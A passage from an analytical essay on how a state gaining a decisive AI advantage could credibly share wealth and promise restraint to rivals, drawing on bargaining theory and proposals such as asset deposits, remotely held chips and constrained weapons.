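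The rising state could instead hand over something now that will become more valuable later. If it gave its rival all of today's wealth and secure ownership of 53 percent of later wealth, the rival would be as well off as if it had fought. The share is so large because the rival would have a good chance of winning a war today. A rival that was already weaker would need much less.

Computing power is an obvious asset to share because it would grow more valuable as AI improved, but chips would also strengthen the country that received them. Powell describes a similar problem with strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights, where each concession leaves the other side better able to demand another. Fearon showed that this need not lead to war if each concession changes the balance only slightly, because the state giving way never finds fighting better than making the next small concession.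 A sudden jump in power is more dangerous. Powell calculates that the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to ensure war, where *d* is the share of everything that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth, that is 25 percentage points. Transferring chips in many small steps would therefore be safer than opening a whole chip industry to a rival at once.

Sharing might also happen through ordinary trade. The German factories in Davidson's example would give Germany machines on its own soil, which an American government couldn't take back by breaking a promise. China gets less of this reassurance while the United States restricts its access to advanced chips.

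### Promises that a much richer state would keep

A lagging state needs to know that it will survive and that it will get a share of the wealth. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their existence. They aren't sure that such an advantage is possible, but they think the fear of it could be enough to provoke an attack.

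In the simplest model, a promise of restraint is credible only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. If the penalty is smaller, an aggressive government can make the promise, wait until it is strong enough and then break it. Spending money now to show goodwill doesn't solve this, because a government that planned to dominate others would have even more reason to spend it, in order to gain time.

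Patell and Guest warn that rapid growth can make a large penalty for breaking a promise trivial. Suppose American output is 100 and domination would be worth 40 percent of it. If the United States deposited assets worth 50 with a third party and would forfeit them if it broke its promise, the penalty would exceed the gain. If output then grew a hundredfold, domination would be worth 4,000 and the deposit would still be worth 50. Growth could also make public disapproval an ineffective deterrent. A state that no longer needed other countries might not care about its reputation abroad, and its own voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy.

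Intentions can change as well. A rival might trust the present American government but not the next one, and a leader who was sincere when power was limited might think differently once domination became easy. Patell and Guest therefore value continuing diplomacy, which gives a rival fresh evidence about what the government wants. They also suggest requiring Congress to take part in any decision to strike first. The law would need careful wording. One earlier bill applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a sudden attack by machines.

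They propose several ways to make the penalty keep up with growth. The United States could increase its deposit as its economy grew, or deposit things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. It could also keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But a dominant state might seize them first, and if it could quickly build replacements, losing them would only delay it. The arrangement would work best if the chips did something the United States couldn't soon do without.

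Other proposals would restrict the weapons themselves. One is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks, or only outside the enemy's territory. A rival would have to check that the limits were real, that neither side could fool the sensors and that the United States had no large arsenal without such limits. Another is a system that would automatically shut down important American military computers if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, because UN sanctions could return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. But a false alarm could disable a country's defenses, and a government could try to build new AI systems outside the scheme. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

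A promised share is believable, then, if the weaker state can protect it after the balance of power has changed. That state might hold the assets on its own territory, have nuclear weapons that still work, or have partners whose cooperation the leader needs. By Davidson's argument about trade, as long as the leader produces less than half of world output, the other countries could form a larger trading bloc and leave it behind if it broke its word. They would lose this power once the leader grew past half, so the best time to agree on shares and put the assets in place is before then.

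American restraint doesn't have to be perfect to prevent a war. A rival may be unsure whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it first and whether an American government would use it to destroy other states. Suppose Chinese leaders think each of the first two is 70 percent likely and the third 90 percent likely. They would see a 44 percent chance of losing their state. If they thought a preventive war would be 30 percent as bad as losing their state, they would attack. Measures that lowered the third estimate to 50 percent would reduce the overall chance to about 25 percent, and the leaders would wait.

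A less vulnerable rival also has less need to trust anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on making its AI systems more resilient and countering new AI weapons, instead of trying to win the race or hold its rivals back. If China did the same, each country could survive falling behind for a time and would have less reason to attack before that happened. But each would have to avoid building defenses so strong that the other feared losing its nuclear deterrent.
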